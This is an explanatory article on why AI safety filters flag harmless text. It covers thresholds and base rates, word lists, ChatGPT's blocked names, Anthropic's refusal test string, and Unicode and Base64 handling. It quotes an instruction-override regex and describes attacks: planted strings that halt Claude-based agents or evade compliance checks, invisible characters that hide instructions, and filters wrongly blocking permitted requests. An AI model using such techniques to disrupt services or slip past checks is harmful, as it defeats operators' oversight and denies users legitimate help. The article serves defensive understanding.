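# False positives in AI safety filters: how harmless strings and unusual formatting trigger them

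## What a safety filter does and how it errs

A safety filter is any component of an AI service that reads a model's input or output and can stop, refuse or redirect the exchange. Companies that offer large language models, the systems behind chat assistants and coding agents, use these filters to keep the models from helping with weapons, computer break-ins and other harm. A filter works from text, which is a poor guide to purpose because a toxicologist and a poisoner can type the same question. Many filters also rely on surface features, such as a particular word, an unusual character, a position in the prompt or an odd layout, which a program can detect without understanding what the text is for. A filter can therefore produce a false positive, by flagging a harmless input, or a false negative, by letting a harmful one through.

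### The path of one request

Suppose a nurse asks a chat assistant which common painkillers are dangerous together. An input filter reads the question before the model does. If the filter flags it, the service may refuse outright or use a fallback, a less capable model that answers instead. Otherwise the question goes to the main model, which may still decline because its developer trained it to refuse certain requests. If the model answers, an output filter reads the reply, often while the model is still producing it, and can cut it off partway. Either filter or the model itself can err on the nurse's harmless question, and she may have no way to tell which of them stopped her.

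An earlier system from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, used one classifier (a program that sorts inputs into classes) to check prompts and another to check replies. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, replaced the pair with a single exchange classifier, which reads each reply alongside the conversation that produced it, because some replies make sense only when read with their prompts.

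Language models write in tokens, short chunks of text such as a word or part of one. The exchange classifier checks the reply in batches of tokens as they arrive, and a single flag blocks the rest of the reply. The classifier therefore has many chances to wrongly flag a long reply, and one token with an extremely high score could cut off a harmless answer. When training the classifier that uses the least compute, Cunningham and colleagues averaged the scores of 16 consecutive tokens, so that only a sustained run of suspicious text counts as harmful.

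### Four kinds of filter

The simplest filter is a set of string rules (a string is a sequence of characters). The developer lists words or patterns, and the program flags any text that contains one. Shire and Kim (2026) wrote such a rule set as a baseline for the tests of prompt-injection detectors in *PIDS-Bench*. Their patterns cover phrases that override instructions, attempts to extract the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), role-play openings and signs of encoded text. The program flags a text after a single match, without weighing one sign against another.

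Prompt injection, the attack these detectors look for, is text that someone puts in a model's input to make it follow their instructions instead of those of its developer or user. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes direct injection, in which the attacker types the text into the service, from indirect injection, in which the text is in a web page or document that the model retrieves while working for someone else. A detector may therefore have to scan retrieved material as well as the user's own words, and any of this text can set it off.

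Developers train a small classifier on texts labelled harmless or harmful, adjusting its internal numbers until its outputs match the labels. The simplest one that Shire and Kim trained counts words and pairs of adjacent words and gives each a weight. Two others, DistilBERT and DeBERTa-v3, are compact neural networks, already trained on general text, that Shire and Kim trained further on about 27,000 labelled prompts. A linear probe needs even less computation. It calculates a weighted sum of the numbers that the main model produces internally while processing a token, so the service needs no second model. For one mid-sized open model, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe takes roughly 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate language model.

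Larger filters are themselves language models. Meta's Llama Guard, for example, is a Llama model further trained to label a conversation as safe or unsafe and to name the category of any violation. A guard model is any separate trained model, large or small, that labels text as safe or unsafe, or as benign or an attack.

Large filters take too much computing to run on everything, so services chain filters together. In Anthropic's newer system, a probe scores every exchange and passes about 5.5% of them to a guard model, and a weighted combination of the two scores decides the outcome. A false positive at the first stage only uses some extra computing time, so the developer can give the probe a low threshold. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes a similar chain for Google's models, in which a language model decides the cases where the probe's score falls between two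 thresholds.

The remaining kind of filter is built into the main model, which developers train to decline some requests. The model does so in its own words, typically with an apology. Shire and Kim point out two practical differences from a separate filter. A user can sometimes get past a mistaken refusal by rephrasing or explaining, but a separate filter's block is final because the input never reaches the model. The operator also has no single number to adjust, because a trained refusal comes from the way the model generates text.

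### Score and threshold

Trained classifiers and guard models usually give each text a score, in most cases between 0 and 1, that estimates the probability that the text is harmful. Even a guard model that answers in words can provide a score. Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, tested a monitor for agents, which are models that carry out tasks by calling tools such as mail clients or payment services. The monitor ends its analysis with a verdict of true or false, and they used the probability it assigned to the token "true" at that point as its score.

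The operator then chooses a threshold, and the filter flags whatever scores at or above it. Many ready-made detectors come with a threshold of 0.5. Shire and Kim's word-counting classifier scored a question about why a certain phrase is risky in a legal research tool at 0.717, and a request for help making such a tool resist hijacking at 0.850. Both are harmless, so they are false positives at a threshold of 0.5. Raising the threshold to 0.8 would let the first through, but it would also let through every real attack that scores between 0.5 and 0.8.

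Two rates describe this tradeoff. The true positive rate is the share of harmful inputs that the filter flags, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that it flags. Raising the threshold never increases either rate. An operator can choose the threshold by setting a target for either one. Cunningham and colleagues started with the rate of refusals they would accept, and for most of their comparisons set the threshold so that the classifier flagged 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations.

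Raising a filter's threshold slightly corrects only the false positives that score just above it, and many score much higher. In one training run, Shire and Kim's DeBERTa classifier scored 1,472 harmless prompts that discuss security or resemble instructions. It gave 62.8% of them a score of 0.1 or less and 32.1% a score of 0.9 or more, with very few in between. The classifier was wrong with high confidence about the high-scoring group, so only a threshold near the top of the scale would let those prompts through.

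### Rare harm and low precision

Precision is the share of flagged inputs that are harmful. It depends on the filter's two error rates and on the base rate, which is the share of all inputs that are harmful. The base rate can outweigh both error rates.

The table shows how a hypothetical filter performs at two false positive rates. The filter receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful, and catches 95% of the harmful ones.

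| | False positive rate 0.5% | False positive rate 0.05% |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests flagged, of 100 | 95 | 95 |
| Harmless requests flagged, of 999,900 | about 5,000 | about 500 |
| Precision | about 2% | about 16% |

A filter that is right about 99.5% of harmless requests thus produces some 53 false flags for every correct one. In general, with π for the base rate, TPR for the true positive rate and FPR for the false positive rate:

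precision = π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR)

The same relation is easier to see in odds. Before any flag, the odds that a request is harmful are 1 to 9,999. A flag multiplies them by the true positive rate divided by the false positive rate, here 0.95 / 0.005 = 190, which gives about 1 to 53. A filter that caught all 100 harmful requests would still have a precision of about 2%, so almost all improvement in precision would have to come from a lower false positive rate.

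The rates in the table are realistic in order of magnitude. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's paper on its first system, reports that the filters raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 sampled conversations, or 19 conversations. The newer system flagged 0.05% of queries in a month-long trial on live traffic, according to Cunningham and colleagues. These figures count all flags or refusals, including correct ones, so they give an upper limit on false positives but not the precision. The figure of 100 harmful requests per million is also an assumption. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) notes that operators rarely know their base rate precisely and recommends reporting precision for a range of plausible base rates.

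This problem was known in computer security long before language models. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson imagined a program watching for break-ins at a small site with 100,000 logged events and two real intrusions a day. One false alarm per 1,000 events would mean about 100 false alarms a day and at most two real ones, a precision of around 2%. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be right. Axelsson also doubted that people would keep investigating alarms that were mostly false, and cited studies of plant operators which suggested that trust collapses well before that point.

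Test sets for AI filters tend to hide this problem because their builders fill them with attacks. Abbasi and colleagues audited eleven evaluations of detectors for hijacked agents and found that attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the samples. Their own detector did fairly well on the usual measure, scoring a randomly chosen attack above a randomly chosen harmless session about 88% of the time. But they calculated that if 2% of sessions were attacks, its precision would be 7.6%, or about 12 false alerts for each true one. Shire and Kim calculated that at a fixed threshold, their best detector's precision would be 89% if one input in ten were an attack, 43% if one in a hundred were, and 7% if one in a thousand were.

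A filter with low precision can still be acceptable. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* argues that the precision an intervention needs depends on the burden it imposes and the harm it prevents. In the paper's example, requiring a callback before a large money transfer can justify more false alarms than blocking routine calls. By that reasoning, a filter that falls back to a weaker model can have lower precision than one that refuses outright, provided the weaker model can do the job.

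### Errors over a session

People rarely send one request and leave. If each harmless request has a probability p of a false flag, the chance of at least one false flag in n requests is

1 − (1 − p)^n

because (1 − p)^n is the chance that all n pass. With p = 0.1% and n = 50, the result is about 5%. A coding agent that sends 500 requests in a day would have a chance of about 39%. The same arithmetic applies inside a single task when a filter checks every step and one flagged step condemns the whole, which is the decision rule of the agent monitor that Abbasi and colleagues tested.

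The formula assumes that every request has the same probability p of a false flag and that a flag on one request doesn't change the probability for the next. Real sessions break this assumption, most obviously because people stick to a subject. The DeBERTa classifier of Shire and Kim wrongly flagged about 1.2% of ordinary harmless prompts but 31% of harmless prompts on security and related topics from public collections. Over ten prompts, the formula gives a 12% chance of a false flag at the lower rate and 98% at the higher one. (Shire and Kim selected the second group by topic to expose errors, so 31% does not predict the rate on any real service.) A classifier that processes the whole conversation can also link requests, because the phrase that triggered one false flag may still be in its input at the next turn.

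When errors are not independent, they can fall mostly on a few users. Suppose one user in a hundred works on material that the filter wrongly flags one time in ten, and the filter never errs on anyone else. The average is still 0.1% per request. About 1% of 50-request sessions contain a false flag, instead of the 5% expected if errors were independent, but these include nearly every session of the affected users. A filter whose average error rate looks negligible can therefore make a service close to unusable for a toxicologist or a security engineer.

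### Attacks on either kind of error

Attackers can also cause these errors deliberately, and security research named two kinds of attack well before the present filters existed. *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) defines an integrity attack as one that gets hostile inputs classified as normal, which means false negatives. An availability attack causes so many errors, both false negatives and false positives, that the system becomes effectively unusable. The paper's examples include a detector that rejects valid e-mail or legitimate web connections. Later usage is narrower. An open textbook from eCampusOntario ties integrity attacks to false negatives and availability attacks to false positives. This sense fits safety filters best.

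Most attention has gone to jailbreaks, which are integrity attacks that use prompts to get harmful content past a model's safeguards. *LLM Safeguard Is a Double-Edged Sword* (Zhang, Xiong and Mao, 2025) examines the opposite case, in which an attacker makes a filter reject someone else's harmless requests. This is a denial-of-service attack, which stops legitimate users from using a system but gives the attacker no forbidden information. In one experiment, inserting a short text made a guard model block over 97% of harmless requests.

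Barreno and colleagues drew a second distinction that applies to safety filters, between causative attacks, which tamper with the data a system learns from, and exploratory attacks, which probe the finished system. Even a plain "request denied" helps an attacker who is probing, since each answer reveals a little more about the boundary between allowed and blocked requests. They also saw that false positives can lead to false negatives, because an administrator whose detector keeps rejecting legitimate traffic may switch it off, which lets hostile traffic through.

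## String matching: word lists, patterns and reserved test strings

A string rule only compares characters, so anyone investigating a false positive can trace it to one entry on the developer's list. Internet providers used such lists in the 1990s. The same mistakes have since recurred in AI products, along with a newer kind involving a string nobody would type by accident.

### Ways to match

The strictest method is exact matching, which flags an input only if the entire input is identical to the listed string. It hardly ever flags harmless text, but it misses the listed string if the input contains anything else.

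Substring matching looks for the listed string anywhere in the text, comparing character by character from each position in turn until it finds a match or reaches the end. Many programs first convert everything to lower case. Some also delete spaces and punctuation so that users cannot hide a word by spreading out its letters, but this creates matches that the writer never typed. For example, "as suspected" becomes "assuspected", which begins with "ass".

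In April 1996 the profanity filter of AOL, an American internet provider, stopped people in the English town of Scunthorpe from opening accounts because the second to fifth letters of the town's name spell an obscenity. Engineers still call this kind of error the Scunthorpe problem. Surnames can trigger the same error. In 2008 the telephone company Verizon at first refused to let a customer called Libshitz use his name in an e-mail address. In October 2026 the games publisher Chaosium renamed a god of the Cthulhu Mythos, a shared world of horror fiction, and said a main reason was that automatic filters were finding a racial slur inside the old name.

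Whole-word matching prevents many of these errors by accepting a match only if it has a space, a punctuation mark or the edge of the text on each side. The table shows how the three methods treat five texts when the only word on the list is "sex".

| Text | Exact | Substring | Whole word |
|---|---|---|---|
| sex | flag | flag | flag |
| RomansInSussex.co.uk | pass | flag | pass |
| Staatsexamen (German for a state examination) | pass | flag | pass |
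| Sexual Offences Bill | pass | flag | pass |
| What sex is this kitten? | pass | flag | flag |

Filters have blocked harmless text that contains "sex" inside a longer word. In 2004 the designer of the Romans in Sussex website reported that many libraries, schools and internet cafés blocked addresses like the site's, although it was meant for schoolchildren. In 2003 British members of parliament found that a new spam filter was blocking e-mails about the Sexual Offences Bill, which they were debating. Matching "sex" only as a whole word would let both through. But whole-word matching also misses every related form of a listed word, so the developer has to add "sexual" separately, and the filter then blocks the e-mails about the bill again.

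Developers who worry more about false negatives than false positives may reject whole-word matching. In 2001, Yahoo's e-mail service began replacing words that can form part of a malicious script. Its filter ignored word boundaries, in case respecting them left a loophole, and changed "eval", a programming command, to "review" even inside longer words. As a result, "medieval" became "medireview" in people's messages.

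Checking word boundaries does not help when the listed word itself has an innocent meaning. In 2006 a local council's filter blocked a Manchester man's objections to a planning application because he had called a structure an "erection". In 2018 a grocery chain's website refused a cake order with the Latin honour "summa cum laude" on it. The customer explained the phrase in the special instructions and received a cake that read "Summa --- Laude". Chinese is written without spaces between words, so a program has no boundary to check. When rumours spread in 2011 that the former Chinese leader Jiang Zemin had died, a block on searches for his surname also stopped searches for the Yangtze, because the surname and the word for river are written with the same character.

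The usual remedy is an allow list, a list of harmless words that the program skips. The New Zealand town of Whakatāne added its own name to one after the filter on its public wireless network treated the first syllable as an obscenity because of how it sounds. But an allow list corrects only the errors that people have noticed, and a long block list produces many that go unnoticed. For example, a block list might have 1,000 entries that each appear in one out of every 100,000 harmless messages. If the entries rarely appear together, the list flags about 1% of harmless messages, even though no single entry looks like a problem. That is twenty times the rate at which Anthropic's newer classifier flagged live traffic.

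A regular expression is a pattern that stands for many strings at once. A developer who wants to catch attempts to override a model's instructions might write

`ignore (all |any )?(previous|prior|above)`

in which a vertical bar separates alternatives and a question mark makes the group before it optional. With three possibilities in the middle ("all", "any" or nothing) and three at the end, the pattern covers nine phrases.

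Suppose a user asks, "Should I ignore previous versions of this form?" The program tries the pattern at each position until a match begins at "ignore". The optional group matches nothing, "previous" matches the next word, and the program flags the request. Whole-word matching doesn't prevent this, because both words appear whole in the sentence. The words "versions of this form" make the question obviously harmless, but they come after the match and don't affect it.

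The developer could narrow the pattern by requiring the word "instructions" shortly afterwards. The question about the form would then pass, but the pattern would still catch "Should I ignore previous dosage instructions from my old doctor?" It would also start missing attacks that don't use that word.

### Using a phrase and mentioning it

Philosophers distinguish between using an expression and mentioning it. "Scunthorpe is in Lincolnshire" uses the name to talk about a town, while "'Scunthorpe' has ten letters" mentions the name to talk about the word. This matters for filters because an attack phrase does harm only when an attacker uses it to give the model an order. A trainer who asks why attackers write "ignore previous" gives no order. The same is true of an engineer who pastes the phrase from a log, and of the user in Shire and Kim's example who asked why a certain phrase is risky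 in a legal research tool.

In the question about the form, the user uses the words in their ordinary sense, about a piece of paper, rather than mentioning them. A string rule matches the same characters in an attack, an ordinary use and a mention. Quotation marks don't reliably identify a mention, because many people leave them out and an attacker can add them. A reader tells the cases apart by the rest of the sentence, and often the rest of the conversation, which the rule does not use.

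Security staff, moderators and the authors of technical documentation often cannot reword such a request, because the phrase is what they need to discuss.

### The names that ended ChatGPT conversations

In late November 2024, users found that ChatGPT replied "I'm unable to produce a response" and ended any conversation containing the name David Mayer. Tests in 404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'* showed that the name had this effect anywhere in a prompt, even midway through a conversation. The names of two American law professors, Jonathan Zittrain and Jonathan Turley, had the same effect. Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT’s Banned Names* lists three more: Brian Hood, David Faber and Guido Scorza.

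Several observations point to a hard-coded rule, one that programmers write into a product instead of training a model to follow it. Gadget Review's *ChatGPT’s Mysterious Name Block Raises Censorship Concerns* reported that developers could get the same names from OpenAI's models through the API, the interface by which other programs use a model. The block was therefore in ChatGPT and not in the model behind it. The rule also seems to have covered replies, not just prompts. 404 Media reported that the error still appeared when users typed the name backwards and asked ChatGPT to read it from right to left, although the prompt did not contain the name in its normal form. Zoeller (2024), in *The Curious Case of David Mayer, the man ChatGPT cannot name*, noted that ChatGPT sometimes began an answer and stopped in mid-sentence, as happens when an output filter finds a match partway through a reply.

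The rule seems to have originated with Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who threatened in 2023 to sue OpenAI for defamation after someone generated false statements about him with ChatGPT. About a month later, a reader told Techdirt that the chatbot broke on Hood's name, some eighteen months before the wider public noticed. Benj Edwards, a reporter at Ars Technica, wrote in a comment below the Techdirt article that the filter dated from April 2023, after a settlement with Hood, and was meant to stop ChatGPT from inventing false information about people. He added that OpenAI had not disputed his reporting. Techdirt is more sceptical in the article itself and treats the reasons for the other names as speculation.

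The events behind Hood's case are clear, and Turley's case is similar. In 2023 ChatGPT falsely claimed that Turley had been accused of sexual harassment, and cited a newspaper article that did not exist. However, he told 404 Media that he had not sued and that nobody from ChatGPT had contacted him. Scorza, an Italian data protection expert, had written publicly about using European privacy law to make OpenAI delete its data on him. Zittrain had not done this, and no one, including him, has convincingly explained why he or Faber was included. One theory was that the rule covered writers whose work figures in the New York Times's copyright lawsuit against OpenAI, but 404 Media tried the names of other such writers and got no errors.

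Mind Matters, quoting TechCrunch, reports that OpenAI confirmed its internal privacy tools had flagged the name David Mayer, and said that ChatGPT may withhold some information about people to protect their privacy. This is consistent with a string rule but does not show which David Mayer OpenAI meant. One candidate is a theatre historian whom terrorist watch lists had earlier confused with a Chechen militant who sometimes used the same name. If OpenAI meant him, crude name matching had affected him twice. Whoever it meant, the rule applied to every David Mayer. Futurism's *Blame John Mayer* reports that one user changed his name to David Mayer in ChatGPT's settings and found that the assistant would not acknowledge it.

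OpenAI lifted the block on that name within days, but The Independent and Entrepreneur found the other five still blocked. In April 2025 the campaign group MRC Free Speech America (2025) asked about Turley several times and got the old error message each time. In *ChatGPT Is Disappearing Its Enemies*, the cartoonist Ted Rall claims that the chatbot refuses his name too because he criticised OpenAI, but he offers little evidence beyond his own experience and a colleague's. It is unclear whether the rule is still in place in late 2026.

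A rule like this keeps a chatbot from inventing accusations against the person named, but it also blocks true information about him and about everyone who shares his name. The user gets an error that Zittrain, quoted by the Berkman Klein Center (2024), compared to Microsoft Windows' "blue screen of death". Turley (2024), in *Ghosted by ChatGPT*, objected that people could disappear from such systems, with little recourse, because the system had made a mistake about them. Techdirt granted that hard-coding may be the cheapest way to avoid nuisance lawsuits but doubted that it could last as more people complain.

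Zoeller warned on 1 December 2024 that people could also use the rule as a weapon, and Entrepreneur reported a similar concern from Ars Technica. Mentioning Turley in a document, deliberately or not, could stop ChatGPT from summarising it. No public account from that time describes a successful attack using the names, but Anthropic's test string soon gave people a more convenient way to attempt one.

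### Anthropic's refusal test string

Anthropic's API can stream a reply, sending each piece of text as the model produces it. Beginning with the Claude 4 models, Anthropic ran classifiers on these streams that could stop a reply partway. The developer's program then received whatever text had already arrived, perhaps a single word, and a stop reason field set to "refusal". According to Anthropic's documentation, no explanatory message followed, and developers still paid for the output produced up to that point. They also had to remove the refused turn from the conversation, or later requests would keep failing.

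Developers needed to check that their programs could handle a refusal that cut off a response mid-sentence without an error message. To trigger the real classifier, they would have had to write a prompt that broke Anthropic's rules, and even then they could not count on a refusal at a particular point. Anthropic therefore published a string that triggered a refusal when sent as a prompt. The security writer Nick Frichette, in *[Deprecated] Claude Magic String Denial of Service*, calls it a great tool for quality testing, because it produced the same result every time without any harmful content. Anthropic documented a second string for another feature, but it did not work reliably in his limited tests.

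The refusal string resembles the EICAR test file, a harmless string that antivirus programs flag by design so that people can test their scanners without handling real malware. The AI agent clawtom makes this comparison in *The Refusal String Attack*, a blog post written after the string had stopped its sessions. The agent adds that the comparison fails in one respect, because people run the EICAR file on their own computers, whereas somebody else can leave the refusal string where an agent will find it.

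Part of the string was a sequence of 64 hexadecimal digits. There are 16^64, or about 10^77, such sequences, so nobody would produce the right one by chance. The rule's false positive rate on ordinary writing was therefore effectively zero, which no word list can achieve. Every harmless text it flagged contained the string because someone had copied it there, either to discuss it or to make Claude stop.

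The string triggered the rule even when it was only part of the prompt. Frichette showed that Claude stopped after reading a file that contained the string, and listed other ways it could reach Claude: a form field that a program pastes into its prompt, a retrieved document, a tool's log, or a chat that several people share. One social media user reported that Claude also stopped when given a link to the documentation page and asked what it was. If so, the rule wrongly blocked text that only mentioned the string, and Claude could not help a developer read the instructions for testing the rule.

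Frichette credits Austin Parker with the original post about this behaviour and describes how attackers could use it. Anyone able to add text to a company's support tickets could halt a Claude-based system that sorted them. A customer could escape a Claude-based compliance check by including the string in their messages, so that a false positive led to a false negative. A sudden refusal would also reveal that a service ran on Claude, which would help someone plan a more specific attack. Frichette links to a case of malware that used the technique. Anthropic had published the string, so obtaining it took no skill, unlike the trigger strings that researchers find by optimisation.

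### Keeping Claude out

Some people saw the string as a way to block Claude from their work. The blogger Aphyr, tired of spam written by language models, added it to every page of his site. His screenshot shows a chat in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 was asked about one of the pages. The chat was paused, with a notice that the model's safety filters had flagged it. A commenter wondered about also putting the string in his code repositories, and Aphyr thought it would probably work.

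In Aphyr's tests, the string took effect only inside an HTML code tag, which tells a browser to display text as program code. Claude appeared to ignore it in the page's header and in ordinary paragraphs. Aphyr offered no explanation. One commenter said the string had done nothing on his own sites, where he had not tried code tags. One person's tests don't establish a general rule about Claude, and Frichette describes the string as working in any part of the prompt. The software that fetches web pages may have removed or changed some of the text before Claude received it. Aphyr also found that Claude often used an older stored copy of a page, so a newly added string could seem to have no effect.

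This use appeals to site owners, but the string stopped both spammers and readers who wanted a post summarised or translated. Those readers saw a safety warning on a page that contained nothing unsafe.

The best-documented incident took place on Wikipedia in early 2026. Tom, an AI agent built on Claude, had been creating articles under the username TomWikiAssist, including ones on Constitutional AI and scalable oversight, according to 404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles*. Its operator was Bryan Jacobs, chief technology officer of Covexent, according to Gadget Review's *AI Agent Gets Banned From Wikipedia*. Volunteer editors questioned the agent and blocked the account for breaking the site's rules on bots. An editor also posted the refusal string on the agent's talk page, with a remark about testing the "claude killswitch". According to *The Interrogation*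 (clawtom, 2026), the editor posted the string twice.

Accounts differ on whether the string worked. The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist* says that it did and that the bot stopped responding, while Gadget Review calls the attempt a failure. The agent's own account explains how they could both be partly right. A scheduled program fetched the talk page at intervals, and clawtom reports that each time the session ended as soon as the text reached Claude. Jacobs then found the cause and repaired the system. The Wikipedian also mentions that the agent answered an editor's question on the talk page some days later. A language model wrote the only detailed technical account, and nobody outside the project has confirmed it, but it agrees with what Frichette and Anthropic say about how the string behaved.

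By that account, the repair took twelve hours, mostly because the failure was hard to recognise. The session stopped without an error message, as it might have after a timeout or a bug. The logs showed violations of the usage policy, which suggested that the agent had done something wrong. Jacobs took away its Wikipedia task, but the sessions kept stopping because earlier runs had left the string in the agent's stored context. He finally cleared that context and added code that replaced the string before any fetched text reached the model. Malwarebytes, a security company, notes that the agent then described ways around the string on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents.

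Frichette reports that Anthropic had patched the behaviour by May 2026 and that the string no longer causes a refusal. The current version of Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* does not mention the string or offer a replacement. It does say that a refusal now comes with a category, such as cyber, and a short explanation, which might have shortened Jacobs's search. It also warns that a refusal arrives as a successful response, so a monitor that counts only errors will miss it.

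### Checking who supplied the string

Before the patch, Frichette had called the string an integration risk rather than a vulnerability in Claude, because the problem arises when developers put text from strangers into a prompt without safeguards. He recommended that developers remove the string from incoming text and watch for sudden rises in refusals. The advice was sound, but it left every developer to guard against a signal that only Anthropic had defined. It also meant adding a second string rule, which would delete the string even from an honest question about it. Anthropic's patch protected all of its customers at once, including those who had never heard of the problem, which suggests that the fault was at least partly in the design of Anthropic's original rule.

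A reserved string acts as a command, so the service needs to check who sent it. Claude receives the developer's instructions, the user's message and any retrieved pages as one long sequence of text, and a search of that sequence finds the string regardless of who wrote it. The service knows the source of the request before it assembles the text, and could use that knowledge. Exact matching, which responds only when the string is the entire prompt, would also have removed most of the danger. Developers could still have run their tests, since the documentation told them to send the string as the prompt. A web page containing the string would have had no effect, and a user who sent the string alone would have stopped only their own conversation.

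A safer design would let developers request a test refusal through a setting in the API call instead of a string in the text, because a web page or talk page comment cannot change that setting. A commenter on Aphyr's post predicted a similar change, in which Anthropic would accept the signal in the body of a request but not in the input. Anthropic could also have limited the string to test accounts or given each developer a private one, although a private string would stop being safe if it leaked.

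None of these checks would have fixed the rule about names. The service can ignore a test signal from anyone who isn't authorized to send it, but any user may have a good reason to write about David Mayer.

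## Invisible characters, encoded text and tests for unusual writing

A string rule can miss a listed word because a computer can store the same visible word in several ways. The writer may have used decorative letters, put an invisible character in the middle or encoded the whole message. Many services therefore convert variant characters to standard ones, delete invisible characters and decode anything that looks encoded before they filter the text. A guard model then splits the result into tokens. Each of these steps can damage harmless text or make it look like an attempt at concealment. Other filters flag any text to which a language model assigns a low probability, regardless of its wording.

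Some of this clean-up happens in software that the filter's developer doesn't control, which may be why Anthropic's test string took effect on Aphyr's pages only inside a code tag.

### Normalisation

Unicode, the standard that computers use for text, gives each character a number called a code point. Some characters can be represented in more than one way, such as é, which can be a single code point or a plain e followed by a code point that adds the accent. The two versions look the same, but a program that compares code points treats them as different. Canonical normalisation converts both to one form. The Unicode Consortium, which maintains the standard, advises in its FAQ that programs should always treat such versions as equal. Canonical normalisation does not change what a text means, so a filter can apply it safely.

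Compatibility normalisation changes more, turning bold mathematical letters, circled letters and the wide letters of East Asian typography into plain ones. Without this, anyone could get a listed word past a filter by choosing a different style of letter. But the style sometimes carries meaning. The Unicode Consortium's annex on normalisation shows i⁹ becoming i9 and ¼ becoming 1/4, and warns that such replacements may cause problems in mathematical notation. An earlier edition explains that the conversion removes the superscript formatting from a raised 5. As a result, 2⁵, which equals 32, becomes 25.

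Compatibility normalisation can mislead any filter that checks quantities. In a pharmacist's question, 1¼ tablets becomes 11/4 tablets, which a guard model could easily misread as eleven. A microbiologist's 10⁶ cells become 106 cells. The Unicode Consortium recommends this normalisation mainly for restricted uses such as identifiers, which don't need exponents or fractions.

Flagging any text that compatibility normalisation changes would catch decorative letters, but it would also catch ordinary office documents. Word processors often insert single-character ellipses, which normalisation replaces with three full stops, and no-break spaces, which it replaces with plain spaces. It is better to normalise a copy of the text for matching against a word list, and give the original to the guard model and the main model.

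Neither kind of normalisation merges letters from different alphabets. The Cyrillic letters in the Russian word "сор", meaning litter, look like the Latin letters in "cop", but they have different code points. Some attackers swap such letters to hide a word, so a developer may add a table that maps each lookalike to its Latin counterpart. The table then turns real Russian words into English ones. Flagging any text that mixes alphabets avoids that error but also flags ordinary writing. Doctors write "β-blocker", physicists write "Δt", and a Russian speaker asking about a USB cable uses two alphabets in one sentence. Japanese normally combines three scripts, often with Latin letters as well.

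### Invisible characters

Unicode includes invisible characters that affect how a program displays the text around them. One of these, the zero-width joiner, combines neighbouring characters into one. For example, a family emoji of two adults and two children consists of four separate emoji, one for each person, with three joiners between them. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Emoji* (2018) has a section on composing such sequences.

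The zero-width non-joiner keeps apart two letters that the script would otherwise connect. Persian writers use it inside everyday words, for example after the prefix in *mi-khāham*, "I want". A long message in carefully typed Persian can contain dozens of non-joiners.

Tag characters are invisible copies of the basic Latin letters, digits and punctuation. Unicode first intended them for mark-up in documents, as *quirks and limitations of emoji flags* (2019) explains, but no longer recommends that use. They are now used in flag emoji. The Welsh flag is a waving black flag followed by the tag letters g, b, w, l and s and a "cancel" tag. A Unicode Consortium committee document gives the codes for England and Scotland as gbeng and gbsct. Any system that claims to support these flags must use the tag sequences, according to *The encoding of the Welsh flag*, a message on Unicode's mailing list.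 Someone who picks the Welsh flag from an emoji keyboard therefore sends six invisible characters. Emojipedia's *Emoji Flags Approved For England, Scotland, Wales* says people should never see the codes.

Filters look for invisible characters because attackers use them too. A joiner inside a listed word stops a string rule from matching it, and tag letters can spell out instructions that a person can't see. *SkillGate* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tests a filter for skill files, which are documents that teach a coding agent to do a particular kind of task. One of the filter's 530 patterns looks for clusters of zero-width characters. If a cluster means several in a row, that pattern is much less likely than a ban to flag harmless text, because a family emoji has only single joiners between visible characters.

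A filter that banned all invisible characters would flag the family emoji, the Persian verb and the Welsh flag emoji. On a service with many Persian-speaking users, almost everything it flagged would be harmless, even if it caught every attack.

Deleting the characters avoids the flag but can change the text:

| Text | Invisible characters | After deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Family emoji with four people | three joiners | four separate people |
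| *mi-khāham* in Persian script | one non-joiner | the same letters, wrongly connected |
| Flag of Wales, England or Scotland | five tag letters and a cancel tag | a plain black flag |
| "Sussex" copied from a web page | one soft hyphen | "Sussex" |

The three flags all become the same black flag. That flag has other meanings, so a filter for extremist symbols could misclassify a rugby fan's message.

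A soft hyphen marks a place where a word may break at the end of a line, and is invisible unless the word breaks there. Deleting it does no harm. But if "Sussex" has a soft hyphen between its syllables, a program that replaces invisible characters with spaces, perhaps to avoid running words together, turns it into "Sus sex". A filter that matches only whole words would have allowed "Sussex", but it now matches "sex".

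A more precise rule would check each character's surroundings. It could accept a joiner between emoji, a non-joiner between letters of a script that connects its letters, and tag characters that follow a black flag, spell one of the three codes and end with the cancel tag. This rule would still flag a few harmless sequences, such as the one for the Texan flag, which most systems cannot display.

### Encoded text

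Base64 encodes any data using 64 ordinary characters (the capital and small letters, the digits and two symbols). It turns every three bytes of data into four characters, so "hello" becomes "aGVsbG8=". E-mail programs use it for attachments, web pages for small images, and administrators for the keys that give them access to a server, but attackers also use it to hide commands.

A filter that searches Base64 text without decoding it will find words by chance. In a case-insensitive search, each letter of a listed word matches two of the 64 characters. If the data are effectively random, as in a compressed image, a given three-letter word has a (2/64)³, or 1 in 32,768, chance of starting at any one position. An image of about 25 kilobytes produces a Base64 string of about 32,768 characters, so a substring search for "sex" would find about one match on average.

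Decoding first makes these accidental matches rarer, because each letter then matches only two of 256 possible byte values. The expected number of matches in the same image falls to about 0.01. But the program has to identify what to decode, and Base64 has few distinguishing marks. A common test looks for a long run of permitted characters whose length is a multiple of four. A hash, which is a short fingerprint calculated from a file, often passes this test. The widely used SHA-256 hash consists of 64 hexadecimal digits, all of which are also Base64 characters, so the program decodes it into 48 meaningless bytes.

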